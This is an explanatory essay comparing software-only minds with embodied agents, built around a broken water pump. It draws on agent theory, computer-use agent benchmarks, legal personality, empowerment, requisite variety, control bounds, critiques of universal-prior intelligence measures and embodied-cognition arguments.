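# Whether a Software-Only Mind Can Do What an Embodied Agent Can

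## What the question asks

A software-only mind runs on computers and has no sensors or limbs of its own, only data links. An embodied agent has a physical body through which it directly senses and acts on its surroundings. Researchers in artificial intelligence and philosophers of mind have long asked whether the first can do everything the second can. The same question arises for uploads, which are software minds that would reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain. Two people can give opposite answers and both be right, because "do" may mean understanding something, bringing it about, or staying in existence without help.

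### One broken pump, two agents

Suppose that the pump on a town's main well stops during the night. The town can give the job of restoring it to either a repairer at the wellhead or an equally knowledgeable and intelligent mind with only a network connection. Such failures are ordinary. *Woodstock water users asked to save water amid well issue* (Sauchelli, 2026) describes one in Vermont, where the water level fell five or six feet overnight. The municipal manager estimated that a further drop of seven feet would have forced a boil-water notice on a system with roughly 800 users.

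Both candidates for the job are agents in the usual technical sense. In the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The repairer's sensors are eyes, ears and fingertips, and the actuators are hands and voice. A program takes in keystrokes, files and network packets, and its direct effects are text on a screen, a changed file or an outgoing packet. Anything that turns an agent's signal into a change in the world can count as an actuator, including a motor, another program or a person who follows instructions. An agent's interface is the set of signals it can receive and send. A virtual action is one whose only direct output is a signal through a computer or network. The networked mind can take only virtual actions, while the repairer can take them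 with a phone and can also work by hand.

How much a virtual action achieves depends on what equipment it can reach, and in a modern water system it may reach a good deal. *System Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)*, a 2002 brief by Lahlou for small utilities, describes field units that measure tank levels, flow, voltage and current and report them to a central computer, from which an operator can also control the well pumps. The units may be in the same building as the computer or on the other side of the country. A programmable logic controller, which EPA (2024), the US environmental regulator, describes as a small industrial computer with inputs and outputs for monitoring and controlling equipment, sits between the computer and the pump. Whether a software-only mind has an actuator at the wellhead depends on whether the utility has connected that controller to a network the mind can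 use.

The kind of fault matters just as much. When pumps at the Burnfoot River station in Ireland tripped in July 2026, operational staff only had to reset them, according to Highland Radio's *Water supply to return to Brae Road area* (2026). Where a controller accepts a remote reset, the networked mind can do this alone, and sooner than a repairer who has to drive there. But when a raw-water pump at the Bronkhorstspruit treatment plant in South Africa broke down on a Wednesday in June 2026, it needed a repair, which technicians finished on the Thursday night, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). The networked mind could diagnose such a fault from the readings, shut the pump off and start a backup if there was one, but it would need a technician to make the repair. It could order the part, talk the technician through the work by phone and watch the flow return.

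In Dutton, Montana, being on site was not enough to solve the problem either. The town's two pumps, built to deliver 120 gallons a minute each, were down to 60 in the summer of 2026 because their impellers, the rotating parts that push the water, were wearing out after six years of an expected 15 to 20. KRTV's *Dutton's water emergency grows more complicated* reports that the electronic monitoring had never worked properly, so staff walked to the flow meter and read it every morning. A software-only mind on the network would not have known about the decline. But nobody on site could repair the pumps, and new ones took 13 weeks to build and deliver. Progress came from an emergency declaration, which let the mayor skip a six-week bidding process, and a $30,000 grant. A software-only mind could prepare the documents for both as well as anyone, though it would need a council and a mayor to give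 them legal force.

### Competence, reach and self-sufficiency

The pump story combines three questions. The first is about competence, which is what a mind can understand, predict and plan. In the story, this means whether the networked mind knows why the flow has halved and what would fix it. The second is about reach, which is the range of outcomes the mind can bring about through its interface, including with the help of others. Here, that means whether water eventually comes out of the tap. The third is about self-sufficiency, which is the ability of a population of software minds to maintain and reproduce itself with no human labour, for example if every technician left for good.

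Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. An engineer with read-only access to the telemetry may fully understand the fault but be unable to change anything. A clerk with the right password could stop every pump in the district without knowing what an impeller is. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of a textbook by Poole and Mackworth, counts a thermostat as an agent because it senses the temperature and switches the heater, though the thermostat arguably does not know its own preferences. A mind that hires a technician has restored the water, but it still depends on the technician and on the people who keep its servers running. Field mice have fed themselves and reproduced for a very long time without understanding hydraulics.

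Although the questions are separate, a narrow interface can limit a mind's competence in practice by limiting its evidence. Russell and Norvig use the term "information gathering" for actions that an agent takes to change what it will perceive next, such as looking both ways before crossing a road. The repairer gathers information in this sense by opening the pump casing. A mind that can neither open the casing nor ask somebody to open it must plan on poorer evidence, however well it reasons. Poole and Mackworth make the general point that whatever does not affect an agent's inputs cannot affect its action. The repairer can detect a fault from the smell of scorched insulation, but a mind whose sensors measure only flow and voltage can detect it only if it also shows up in those readings.

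### What counts as a body

A "software-only" mind still needs physical hardware. Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, an abstract rule that assigns an action to every possible history of percepts, from the agent program, which carries out the rule and runs within some physical system. The networked mind runs in a building with a power supply, cooling and cables, so a power cut that stops the town's pump may stop the mind too.

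The networked mind differs from the repairer in how it connects with its surroundings, but "embodied" has several meanings. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, distinguishes six. On the loosest, which Ziemke takes from Quick and colleagues, a system is embodied in an environment if, as long as both exist, some states of each can disturb the state of the other. The networked mind easily meets this definition, but so does a granite outcrop in the Antarctic wind, an example from Quick and colleagues themselves. Ziemke objects that such a definition does not distinguish a thinking system from a rock. Requiring a physical body excludes software agents but still includes tables and chairs. Stricter notions require a form like an organism's, or a living organism. Some of their defenders hold that thought itself needs such a body, which is a dispute about competence.

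To judge what an agent can bring about, it helps to distinguish a body of one's own from a remotely operated body and a virtual one. The repairer has the first. A robot at the wellhead controlled by a distant computer would give the networked mind the second, and the communication link would be a working part of that body. Dai, Xiang and Yang (2026), in *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents*, explain how demanding that link can be. Robot control often runs in cycles of one millisecond, with less than a microsecond of variation, and a robot may fall over if even 1% of commands arrive ten milliseconds late. Human operators tolerate a delay of about 100 milliseconds in what they see but only about 10 in what they feel. Partly for such reasons, robot arms in today's factories mostly run on local programs. A remotely operated robot may therefore do its own balancing and gripping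 while the distant mind chooses the task, which would make the robot more like the mind's assistant than part of its body.

A virtual body is a simulated body in a simulated environment. A mind with one could walk around a model of the pump house, take the model pump apart and perhaps learn from it, but it could not move real water unless something outside the simulation carried a signal to a real machine. Dai and colleagues leave virtual bodies out of their definition of embodied agents for this reason, while noting that other researchers include them. Simulated and digital settings can still be difficult. Russell and Norvig point out that a robot sorting parts on a conveyor belt, with steady lighting and two possible actions, may have a far simpler environment than a program working on the internet. A virtual body can thus add a lot to a mind's competence, but it adds to the mind's physical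 reach only indirectly.

### The same helpers for both sides

People with bodies also get others to fix a pump, as a networked mind does. Woodstock's officials relied on workers to get the pump running again, and the town hired a contractor for the permanent repair. The repairer also depends on others, arriving in a van that other people built, with a spare part from a factory, at an employer's expense. Without these, a person at the top of a well with bare hands can do very little about a failed pump.

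A fair comparison gives the software and the embodied agent access to tools, staff, money and legal authority on the same terms, so that either both work alone or both have help. People break this rule when they compare a human supported by a whole economy with an isolated program, or when they credit the program with any technician it might hire but assume the human works unaided.

Russell and Norvig's account of rational action makes the rule more exact. What it is rational to do depends on the measure of success, the agent's prior knowledge, the actions open to it and its percepts so far. In the pump case, both agents have the same measure of success, which is getting the town water, and the same knowledge of pumps, but their actions and percepts differ. Strictly, they can never have the same agent function, because the embodied agent's function maps sights and smells to movements, while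 the software's maps data to data. "Equally able" therefore has to mean equal in knowledge and reasoning, and the experiment is to vary the interface and see what changes.

Under this rule, the gap between the two depends heavily on the setting. If each works alone, the repairer with a toolbox does better whenever the fault is mechanical. If both have a willing technician and a parts supplier, the remaining differences are mostly delay, expense and how well the technician describes what they see. How much of a disadvantage this is in practice, with hired people or with robots, is an empirical question.

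*Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, an earlier edition of the Poole and Mackworth text, allows a single agent to consist of an advice-giving computer together with a human who supplies the observations and carries out the task. That is a reasonable way to count reach but a bad way to count competence, which depends on whose thinking solved the problem. A technician who quietly corrected a wrong diagnosis would raise the computer's score. Neither the software mind nor the human repairer works entirely alone. Without the people who maintain its network and electricity, the mind would have nothing, while the repairer would at least keep a pair of hands. This difference concerns self-sufficiency, which is fairer to judge for a population, because it takes humanity as a whole, not a single repairer, to grow the food, smelt the steel and train the next repairer.

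### Turing's two routes

Most of these distinctions already appear in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it, but conceded that it could not follow an ordinary child's schooling because, without legs, it could not go out and fill the coal scuttle. The orders that a machine without limbs can obey, he wrote, are bound to be "of a rather intellectual character", such as doing homework. He did not see this as a serious obstacle, because the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that teaching works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. In the terms used above, Turing accepted a loss of reach but denied that it entailed a loss of competence. Keller's example only partly supports him, since she learned language through her hands.

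At the end of the paper, Turing asked where the work should begin and described two approaches, neither of which gave the machine hands. One, which he said many people favoured, was to start with a very abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it to understand and speak English by pointing things out and naming them, as one does with a child. He did not know which was right and thought researchers should try both.

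The abstract route went faster at first. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec (1995) recalled the shock at the end of the 1960s, when reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1995 two desk-sized computers could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but no robot could see and grasp the pieces as well as an average person. Moravec's explanation was that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and rational thought over perhaps less than a hundred thousand. He expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robotics. Language models have since followed neither of the routes Turing described, because they learned English mostly from written text, without anyone pointing things out to them.

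### Software agents at the computer in late 2026

Programs built on such models now operate ordinary computers, through an interface close to that of the networked mind at the pump. On OSWorld, a benchmark that runs real desktop systems inside virtual machines, an agent receives screenshots and sends back mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains. The tasks have grown longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports an average of more than 250 agent steps per task, against fewer than 30 in the first version, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) puts the median time a person needs for one of the new version's 108 workflows at about 1.6 hours. Google offers consumers the same kind of tool in its Gemini app for the Mac, which fills in forms, sorts files and builds slideshows, according to The News' *Google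 adds AI-powered computer use to Gemini app on macOS*. The app stops for logins, payments and other sensitive actions, as Appleosophy's *Google's Gemini App for Mac Can Now Control Desktop Apps* notes. The agents' weak point is reliability on long tasks. A study of 27 November 2026 tested agents on six platforms, from Windows to Android, and found that they fell significantly short of human performance on such tasks, according to Ellis in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*. OpenAI says that in its own research work, agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour assignments without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones, up from 13%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* includes no outside confirmation of these figures. Work that looks finished can still contain mistakes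 that take a person considerable effort to correct, so the agents often need close supervision.

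## What can be done by sending and receiving signals

Whether a software-only mind can finish a task by sending signals depends on what the task requires. An email can be enough to resign from a job, but not to fix a seized bearing, which takes physical work.

### Three kinds of action

Some jobs consist only of producing information. A proof is complete when every step follows from earlier ones, and a program is complete when it meets its specification. Translations, repair schedules and moves in an online chess game are also jobs of this kind. A sufficiently competent software-only mind can do them alone, and a body gives no advantage. The finished work can still be wrong, as when a thorough, well-argued diagnosis of the town's pump names the wrong fault.

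Promises, payments and contracts are complete only when others recognise them. The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that someone who says "I promise" in the right circumstances is making a promise, not describing one. A stranger who breaks a bottle against a new ship and shouts out a name has not named it, because he has no authority to do so. John Searle later gave a general formula for the facts that such acts create, in which one thing counts as another in a certain context, as a printed slip counts as money. In many cases the thing that counts can be a signal, such as a click that accepts a contract or a changed number in a bank's database that makes a payment. A software-only mind with a data link can physically send such signals, but it may lack the standing for them to count.

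Repairing something or cooking a meal requires moving matter. A signal can start or steer the work, but a motor, a hand or some other actuator has to finish it.

Most projects combine informational, institutional and physical actions. In Dutton, the Montana town with the worn-out pumps, writing the grant application was informational, declaring the emergency was institutional, and installing new pumps was physical.

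### Whether actions in a virtual world are real

Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology, applied Searle's account to virtual environments and concluded that a virtual rock or apple can only simulate a physical one. Money, property and contracts, however, can really exist in a virtual world, because they depend on collective acceptance and not on what they are made of. John Danaher draws a similar line in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He writes that an apple is essentially physical, so a virtual one can never be real. But a program that learned from crime data and solved new cases would be a real detective of a kind, though not a human one. By the same reasoning, a program that finds the fault in a pump has really diagnosed it.

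David Chalmers goes further than Brey. In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) defends "virtual digitalism", the view that virtual objects are real digital objects, against the view that they are fictional. In the Futures Podcast interview *Virtual Reality is Genuine Reality w/ David Chalmers*, he describes such objects as computational processes running on a computer, and he rejects William Gibson's picture of cyberspace as a shared hallucination. On his view, those processes exist whether or not anyone is looking, and they affect one another and users. If the objects are real, the events that involve them really take place. He writes in *Reality+* (2022), in a line quoted by his critic Champagne (2024), that "What happens in VR really happens". A user who knows what kind of objects these are need not be under an illusion, and life among them can have roughly the same sort of value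 as life elsewhere.

The game scholar Jesper Juul disagrees with Chalmers. In *Virtual Reality*, he distinguishes what a virtual world's programming implements from what the user has to imagine, and argues that a virtual object does not match the functions or complexity of its ordinary counterpart. For example, a virtual pump's casing opens only if a programmer made it able to open, and its bearings wear only if somebody wrote a rule for wear. Claus Beisbart raises a different objection in *Virtual Realism* (2019), arguing that if Chalmers's view is sound, it should also apply to the objects in scientific computer simulations. An engineer's model of the town's well would then contain real digital water.

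Chalmers can accept that consequence, since he claims that virtual water is real as a digital object, not that anyone could drink it. In *The Virtual as the Digital*, his reply to seven commentaries, he still identifies virtual objects with digital objects and works out in more detail what data structures are. The dispute doesn't affect how much a software-only mind can do in the physical world. Juul's objection matters more for what the mind can learn, because a mind that practises on a simplified pump can learn only what the simplified version includes.

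### Acting without legal personality

When a software-only mind orders a spare part, the supplier needs someone to bill, and to sue if the bill goes unpaid. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary on a marketplace where software hires people, explains that the software cannot fill this role because it has no legal identity. The contract must therefore belong to the developer who built the software, the company that owns the account or the platform. The lawyer regards the choice among them as unresolved.

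The mind can therefore find the supplier, negotiate the price and send the purchase order, but the order binds the utility that the mind acts for. If the utility withdraws the mind's authority, the mind can send the same message the next day and buy nothing. The mind also cannot own the spare part or sue the supplier in its own name. The law currently treats software as an instrument within a rule-governed order rather than a participant in it, a distinction Bakshi (2026) draws in *What General Intelligence Requires*.

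The lack of a responsible party is also a problem for everyone who deals with the mind. Criminal liability generally rests on intent, knowledge or recklessness, and civil liability on what the defendant should have foreseen. JURIST points out that a program with a broad goal may issue an unlawful instruction that the person who deployed it did not write or review and could not have predicted. A cautious bank or supplier may therefore insist on a human signature.

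Legal personality doesn't guarantee recognition either. The commentary describes how its author signed up as a worker from Iran and the marketplace refused to offer paid tasks in that country. The repairer at the wellhead can sign a contract but can't declare a municipal emergency, which requires a mayor. Still, the repairer has some legal standing of their own, while the software has to rely entirely on that of others.

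A software-only mind might be able to do a great deal through a company. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that gradually replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own stock until it has no owner. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice. If he was right, software could control a legal person without being one, although people with legal standing would first have to found the company. His thought experiment concerned the law of its time and does not show that a court today would uphold such a company's actions.

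### Counting the results an agent can tell apart

Sorting actions shows which ones an agent can complete by sending a signal, but not how much the agent can do through a given interface. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this in 2005 and named it empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce it in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew gives them more options.

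The definition uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among N equally likely possibilities has log₂ N bits. The mutual information between an agent's action A and its later observation S is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all the ways in which the agent might choose its actions:

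E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Suppose the networked mind can send a courier one of four orders: take a spare part to the wellhead, the workshop or the town hall, or bring it back to the depot. The courier always obeys and sends back a photo of the place. If the four photos look different, the mind can produce four distinguishable results, and its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the workshop and the town hall have identical doors and the mind cannot tell their photos apart, only three results are distinguishable, and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

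The maximum in the definition matters here because the mutual information depends on how often the mind chooses each order. If it chose among the four orders with equal probability, half the photos would show a grey door, and the mutual information would be only 1.5 bits. To reach 1.58 bits, it has to make the three kinds of photo equally likely by giving the two confusable orders a combined one third of its choices. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives a more extreme example, in which 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, the mutual information is near zero, but its empowerment is a full bit because it has two distinct options.

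Noise lowers the figure too. With two orders and a courier who confuses them one time in ten, the capacity is about 0.53 bits. Longer sequences of actions usually raise the capacity, but it grows much more slowly than the number of possible sequences. In the grid maze that Klyubin and colleagues first used, an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 3,125 sequences, but even without walls they lead to at most 61 squares, so the capacity is at most just under six bits.

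An agent may also be mistaken about its options. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from how the environment actually responds, from subjective empowerment, calculated from the agent's beliefs about how it responds. If the courier secretly takes every part to the depot and sends a photo from there, the mind may believe it has two bits of control when it has none. But if the courier sat in the van and sent an old photo to match each order, calculating objective empowerment would not reveal the fraud. The result would still be two bits, because the mind's observations would still depend on its orders.

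That case shows how empowerment differs from reach. Empowerment counts only differences that return to the agent's own sensors, while reach also includes effects the agent never senses. A mind that could open a dam but never receive any sign of the result would have an empowerment of zero for that action. Empowerment also ignores the size of an effect. If the mind sees the result, a command that switches on a lamp and a command that opens a dam count for one bit each, and a thousand distinguishable shades of lamp count for about ten. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes a related point, that empowerment measures possibility and not reward. Comparing what two agents can achieve also requires knowing what the outcomes are and how much they matter.

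### What control requires

An operator restoring a water supply wants one result, a steady flow, whatever happens to the pump. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, set out what this requires. His principle, usually called the law of requisite variety (Ashby, 1968, *Variety, constraint, and the law of requisite variety*), is that an agent can hold an outcome steady against many different disturbances only if it has enough different responses. *Variety* here means the number of distinguishable possibilities, or the logarithm of that number.

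Let D be the disturbance, R the regulator's response and O the outcome. In entropies, the law is:

H(O) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

The inequality depends on two conditions, which *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) states explicitly. For any fixed response, different disturbances must produce different outcomes, and the regulator must always respond to a given disturbance in the same way. Under these conditions, once the response is known, the remaining uncertainty about the outcome equals the remaining uncertainty about the disturbance, which is H(D) − H(R). When the response is not known, uncertainty about the outcome is at least this large.

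Suppose eight equally likely combinations of demand and pressure would each leave the town's tank at a different level, which amounts to three bits of disturbance. A controller with two commands has at most one bit of response, so at least two bits of uncertainty remain. At best, it can reduce the eight possible levels to four. It would need eight different commands to guarantee a single level.

The condition about disturbances is easy to overlook. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) notes that the law depends heavily on how disturbances are counted, and that real applications must satisfy this condition. A lid on the tank keeps out leaves, birds and dust with one unchanging response, because with the lid on they all lead to the same outcome. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" for reasons of this kind, and warns that engineers who treat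 it as an empirical truth may overlook effective controllers. The mathematics holds where its conditions are met, which depends on the particular well.

Ashby's law, like empowerment, does not take size into account. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) proposes a version in which large changes in the environment require responses on a similarly large scale. For example, one sluice gate is more useful against a flood than a thousand different warning messages.

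A software-only mind can usually send a wide variety of messages. A message of 100 characters drawn from 26 letters and a space can carry about 475 bits. How much of this variety affects the world depends on what receives the message. A pump controller with two commands can act on at most one bit at a time, while a technician who understands English can act on distinctions that no one programmed in advance. The same mind, using the same cable, may therefore have a narrow or a wide reach depending entirely on the actuator.

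Responses also have to fit the situation, and this takes observation. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved how much it can contribute. They compare open-loop control, in which the controller acts without looking, with closed-loop control, in which it first measures the system. Let X be the system's initial state, C the controller's state after measurement and ΔH the resulting reduction in the system's entropy. Their bound is:

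ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, max) + I(X; C)

In words, each bit that the controller learns about the system can improve on the best blind control by at most one bit.

Their worked example is a system with two states and a controller that can only leave the state alone or flip it. A valve with a toggle command works the same way. If the valve is equally likely to be open or shut, a controller that can't read the position achieves nothing, since toggling an unknown position gives another unknown position. If the controller first reads the position correctly, it gains one bit of information and can ensure the valve ends up shut. With a sensor that is wrong 11% of the time, it gains only about half a bit and removes only that much uncertainty.

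A sensor that was wrong every time would also give perfect control by this standard, because the valve would always end up in the same wrong position. The bound concerns how predictable the result is, not whether it is the desired one.

Better actuators can make up for missing observations. A controller that sends a "shut" command instead of a toggle command needs no reading, because the result is the same from either starting position. A remote reset works similarly when it returns a tripped pump to a known state. The open-loop term in the inequality accounts for such cases. A networked mind with poor sensors should therefore prefer commands whose result does not depend on the starting conditions.

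The simple inequality covers one round of measurement and action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the inequality's extension to several rounds very weak. The extension adds up the information from each round but leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the current action, so some strategies satisfy the resulting limit and others may not. Touchette and Lloyd offer a step-by-step version that accounts for the history of control. A mind that has watched the same pump for months may thus have useful information that today's reading does not contain.

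Neither result depends on what the controller is made of. In both, the repairer's sense of smell matters only because it provides more information about the system's state, I(X; C), than a flow meter does, and adding a temperature sensor could make up the difference.

### Whether software has an intelligence of its own

Empowerment and the control bounds describe an agent together with its connections to the world. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) argues that intelligence has to be treated in the same way, and that the idea of an intelligent program is therefore flawed from the start. He calls the idea of a software mind directing a hardware body "computational dualism", comparing it to Descartes's theory that an immaterial mind moves the body through the pineal gland. Software, in his view, is only a state of hardware.

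Bennett expresses the argument as a chain of functions, where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the interpreter that runs it, and f₃ is the reality in which it pursues its goals. We observe the performance of f₃(f₂(f₁)). Since this depends on the interpreter as well as the software, he concludes that any claim about the performance of f₁ alone is subjective.

The argument relies on a result about AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and gives each an initial weight, which is higher if a shorter program can describe the environment. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Program length depends on the programming language, which is set here by the choice of a universal Turing machine, a formal model of a general-purpose computer.

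The choice of machine hardly matters for pure prediction, because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guesses.

Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". They start with any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. They then choose the machine so that AIXI initially gives great weight to one environment, which behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. As long as AIXI follows the policy, everything it observes fits this environment exactly as well as the ordinary one, so no evidence weakens its expectation of the penalty. AIXI departs from the policy only if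 it expects almost no reward from following it. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can hold AIXI to a policy that is right one time in three, worse than guessing at random.

The result also undermines a well-known measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, which adds up the reward that a policy π would earn in each computable environment ν, weighted by w(ν):

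Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

Here V is the expected discounted reward. AIXI gets the highest score if the measure and the agent use the same machine, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum if they use different ones. For any margin, there is a machine for which the policy "do nothing" scores within that margin of the maximum. The change of machine can be small. If the agent abandons the policy when its expected reward falls to one thousandth, the altered machine needs only ten extra bits to simulate the original.

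As a remedy, Bennett proposes describing the mind as part of its environment. He defines an "abstraction layer", a finite set of statements that a particular physical system can express, and measures intelligence by how efficiently the system generalises from examples within that layer. Among the policies that fit the examples, the best is the "weakest", meaning the one compatible with the most further possibilities. The choice of layer limits how well any policy can do. Since every real system has a finite layer, he infers that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed. This inference is doubtful, because a finite layer implies that there is a limit but not how high that limit is.

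The best reply to the argument is that f₂ stands for both the universal Turing machine in Leike and Hutter's theorems and the computer on which the agent runs. The universal Turing machine fixes the agent's initial beliefs about the world. Changing it produces an agent with different beliefs, and an agent with absurd beliefs will predictably perform badly. Moving a program to another physical computer that executes the same instructions correctly doesn't change its outputs for the same inputs, apart from timing. Bennett himself describes his functional notation as an informal analogy, and the theorems don't carry over from one meaning of "interpreter" to the other.

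Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind the bad priors unnatural, though no one has yet found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. They attribute the failure to a lack of exploration. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores deliberately and eventually achieves the best possible average value in every computable environment, whichever machine it starts from. But it must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be disastrous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where nothing it does makes any difference.

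A quantity that depends on circumstances can still be measured. If two chess programs play each other on identical computers with the same time limits, the score reflects the difference between the programs, even though it doesn't show how either would perform on a pocket calculator. In the same way, a tester can give several software minds the same instruments, pump and technician, and see which restores the water most often.

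Bennett is right that a claim about what a program can do is incomplete unless it specifies the hardware, the interface and the task. The same is true of claims about the repairer, whose brain can do nothing at the wellhead without nerves and muscles. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that software is less capable than an embodied agent when both have equally good connections to the world.

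## Whether a mind needs a body to think and understand

If thinking itself needed a body, a software-only mind would not match an embodied one even with equally good connections to the world. Several traditions in philosophy and robotics hold that thinking does need a body. Their defenders make at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The constitutive claim is that bodily processes are part of thinking. The developmental claim is that a mind has to grow up with a body, even if it could later manage without one. The grounding claim is that the word "pump", or whatever stands for pumps inside a mind, is about pumps only because sensory or causal contact links it to them. The practical claim is that skill depends on live feedback from whatever one is working on. A software-only mind that knows a pump only through flow readings fails the constitutive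 test because it has no body, but it may well pass the grounding test because the readings come from the pump.

### Thinking as something a body does

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch made the best-known case for the constitutive claim in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Perceiving is a kind of acting. An animal sees by moving its eyes, head and body and registering how the view changes.
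2. The recurring links between movement and sensation form the basic structures of the mind.
3. Abstract thought grows out of these structures and continues to depend on them.
4. Only a creature with a body can have them.

If all four hold, the body is part of the machinery of thought and does more than supply it with data.

The book supports the link between seeing and moving with an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark and let them see only while they were in pairs on a small carousel. One kitten turned the carousel by walking, while the other rode in a gondola and saw much the same scene without controlling the motion. Afterwards, the walkers used their eyes normally. The riders did not put out a paw as a surface came towards them or avoid an apparent drop, though they recovered after about two days of moving freely in the light. The experiment is good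 evidence that kittens need to move to learn to guide their movements by sight, but it offers little support for extending that conclusion to abstract thought.

Critics object most strongly to that step. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, separates the weak thesis that some thinking includes bodily processes from the strong thesis that all of it does. He finds the weak thesis much more plausible. He argues against the strong one by imagining "pure thinkers", which can think but have never had senses or even mental images. A simple case would be an AI system that did only arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and then proving that there are infinitely many primes.

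Such a mind seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He considers five possible reasons: that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience, that all thoughts consist partly of relations to the environment, and that all thinking runs partly through outside tools, through the body, or through movement. He accepts that each claim is true in some cases but finds the argument that it is true in all cases weak. Lawrence Barsalou, a leading defender of the view that human concepts have a sensory basis, allows that AI systems might have concepts of another kind.

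Someone who holds that thinking requires a body could reply that science may one day discover that thinking is a bodily process, much as chemistry discovered what water is. The arithmetic machine would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He answers that a machine that schminked would be on a par with a human who thinks. This answer is enough for the question of what software can do, because a town with a dry tap needs a correct diagnosis, whether or not the process that produced it counts as thinking. But the argument establishes only that a pure thinker is possible. It gives no reason to expect that anyone can build one, or that it would know much about practical matters such as wells.

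Another argument for the constitutive claim starts from life itself. The biologists Varela and Humberto Maturana held that living is already a process of cognition, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has argued that rationality depends on the body's regulation of its own state. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reply that staying alive is a long and difficult goal in a changing environment, and that a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could demand just as much intelligence. It is a separate question whether such a goal could matter to a software mind as survival matters to an animal, since a mind can restore a water supply even if the task doesn't matter to it in that way.

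### Background knowledge and infancy

Turing thought that a machine without legs could still learn from a teacher. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that teaching would not give a machine what people have before they are taught.

Dreyfus argues that a rule such as "If the flow falls, check the impeller" holds only when other things are equal, and that any further rule for deciding when they are equal has the same gap. In his view, people escape this regress because they already grasp their situation through a background of skills and expectations that they have never put into words. He thinks they acquire that background by living with a human body and human needs in a human culture. A machine without such a life would have to receive the background as an endless list of facts. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later gave a similar account of how skill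 develops, in which a novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an expert does so without consulting any rule.

This was a serious objection to programs that ran on explicit rules, as most AI programs did in 1972. It does not apply directly to neural networks, which learn from examples. Dreyfus recognised this, and by 1992 he was arguing mainly that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, emotions and bodily abilities.

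Language models give reason to doubt that premise. The people who wrote their training text had bodies, needs and cultures, and their writing may carry traces of much of what Dreyfus called background. Chalmers suggests that extensive training on text gives the models much of this background. He grants that a text-only model has no bodily know-how, but cites work in which brief further training adapted a text model's representations for controlling a body. He infers that the gap between knowing facts and knowing how is smaller in these systems than Dreyfus's argument requires.

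Dreyfus also thought that discrete symbols cannot capture everything in the continuous world, and Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people learn from physical experience and cannot express in words. Ma and Narayanan answer that, under the sampling theorem, a digital recording can reproduce a continuous signal exactly if it takes samples at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. They add that beyond the limits of human sight and hearing, people cannot tell a finer recording from a coarser one. Their argument is correct but applies only where someone has placed a sensor.

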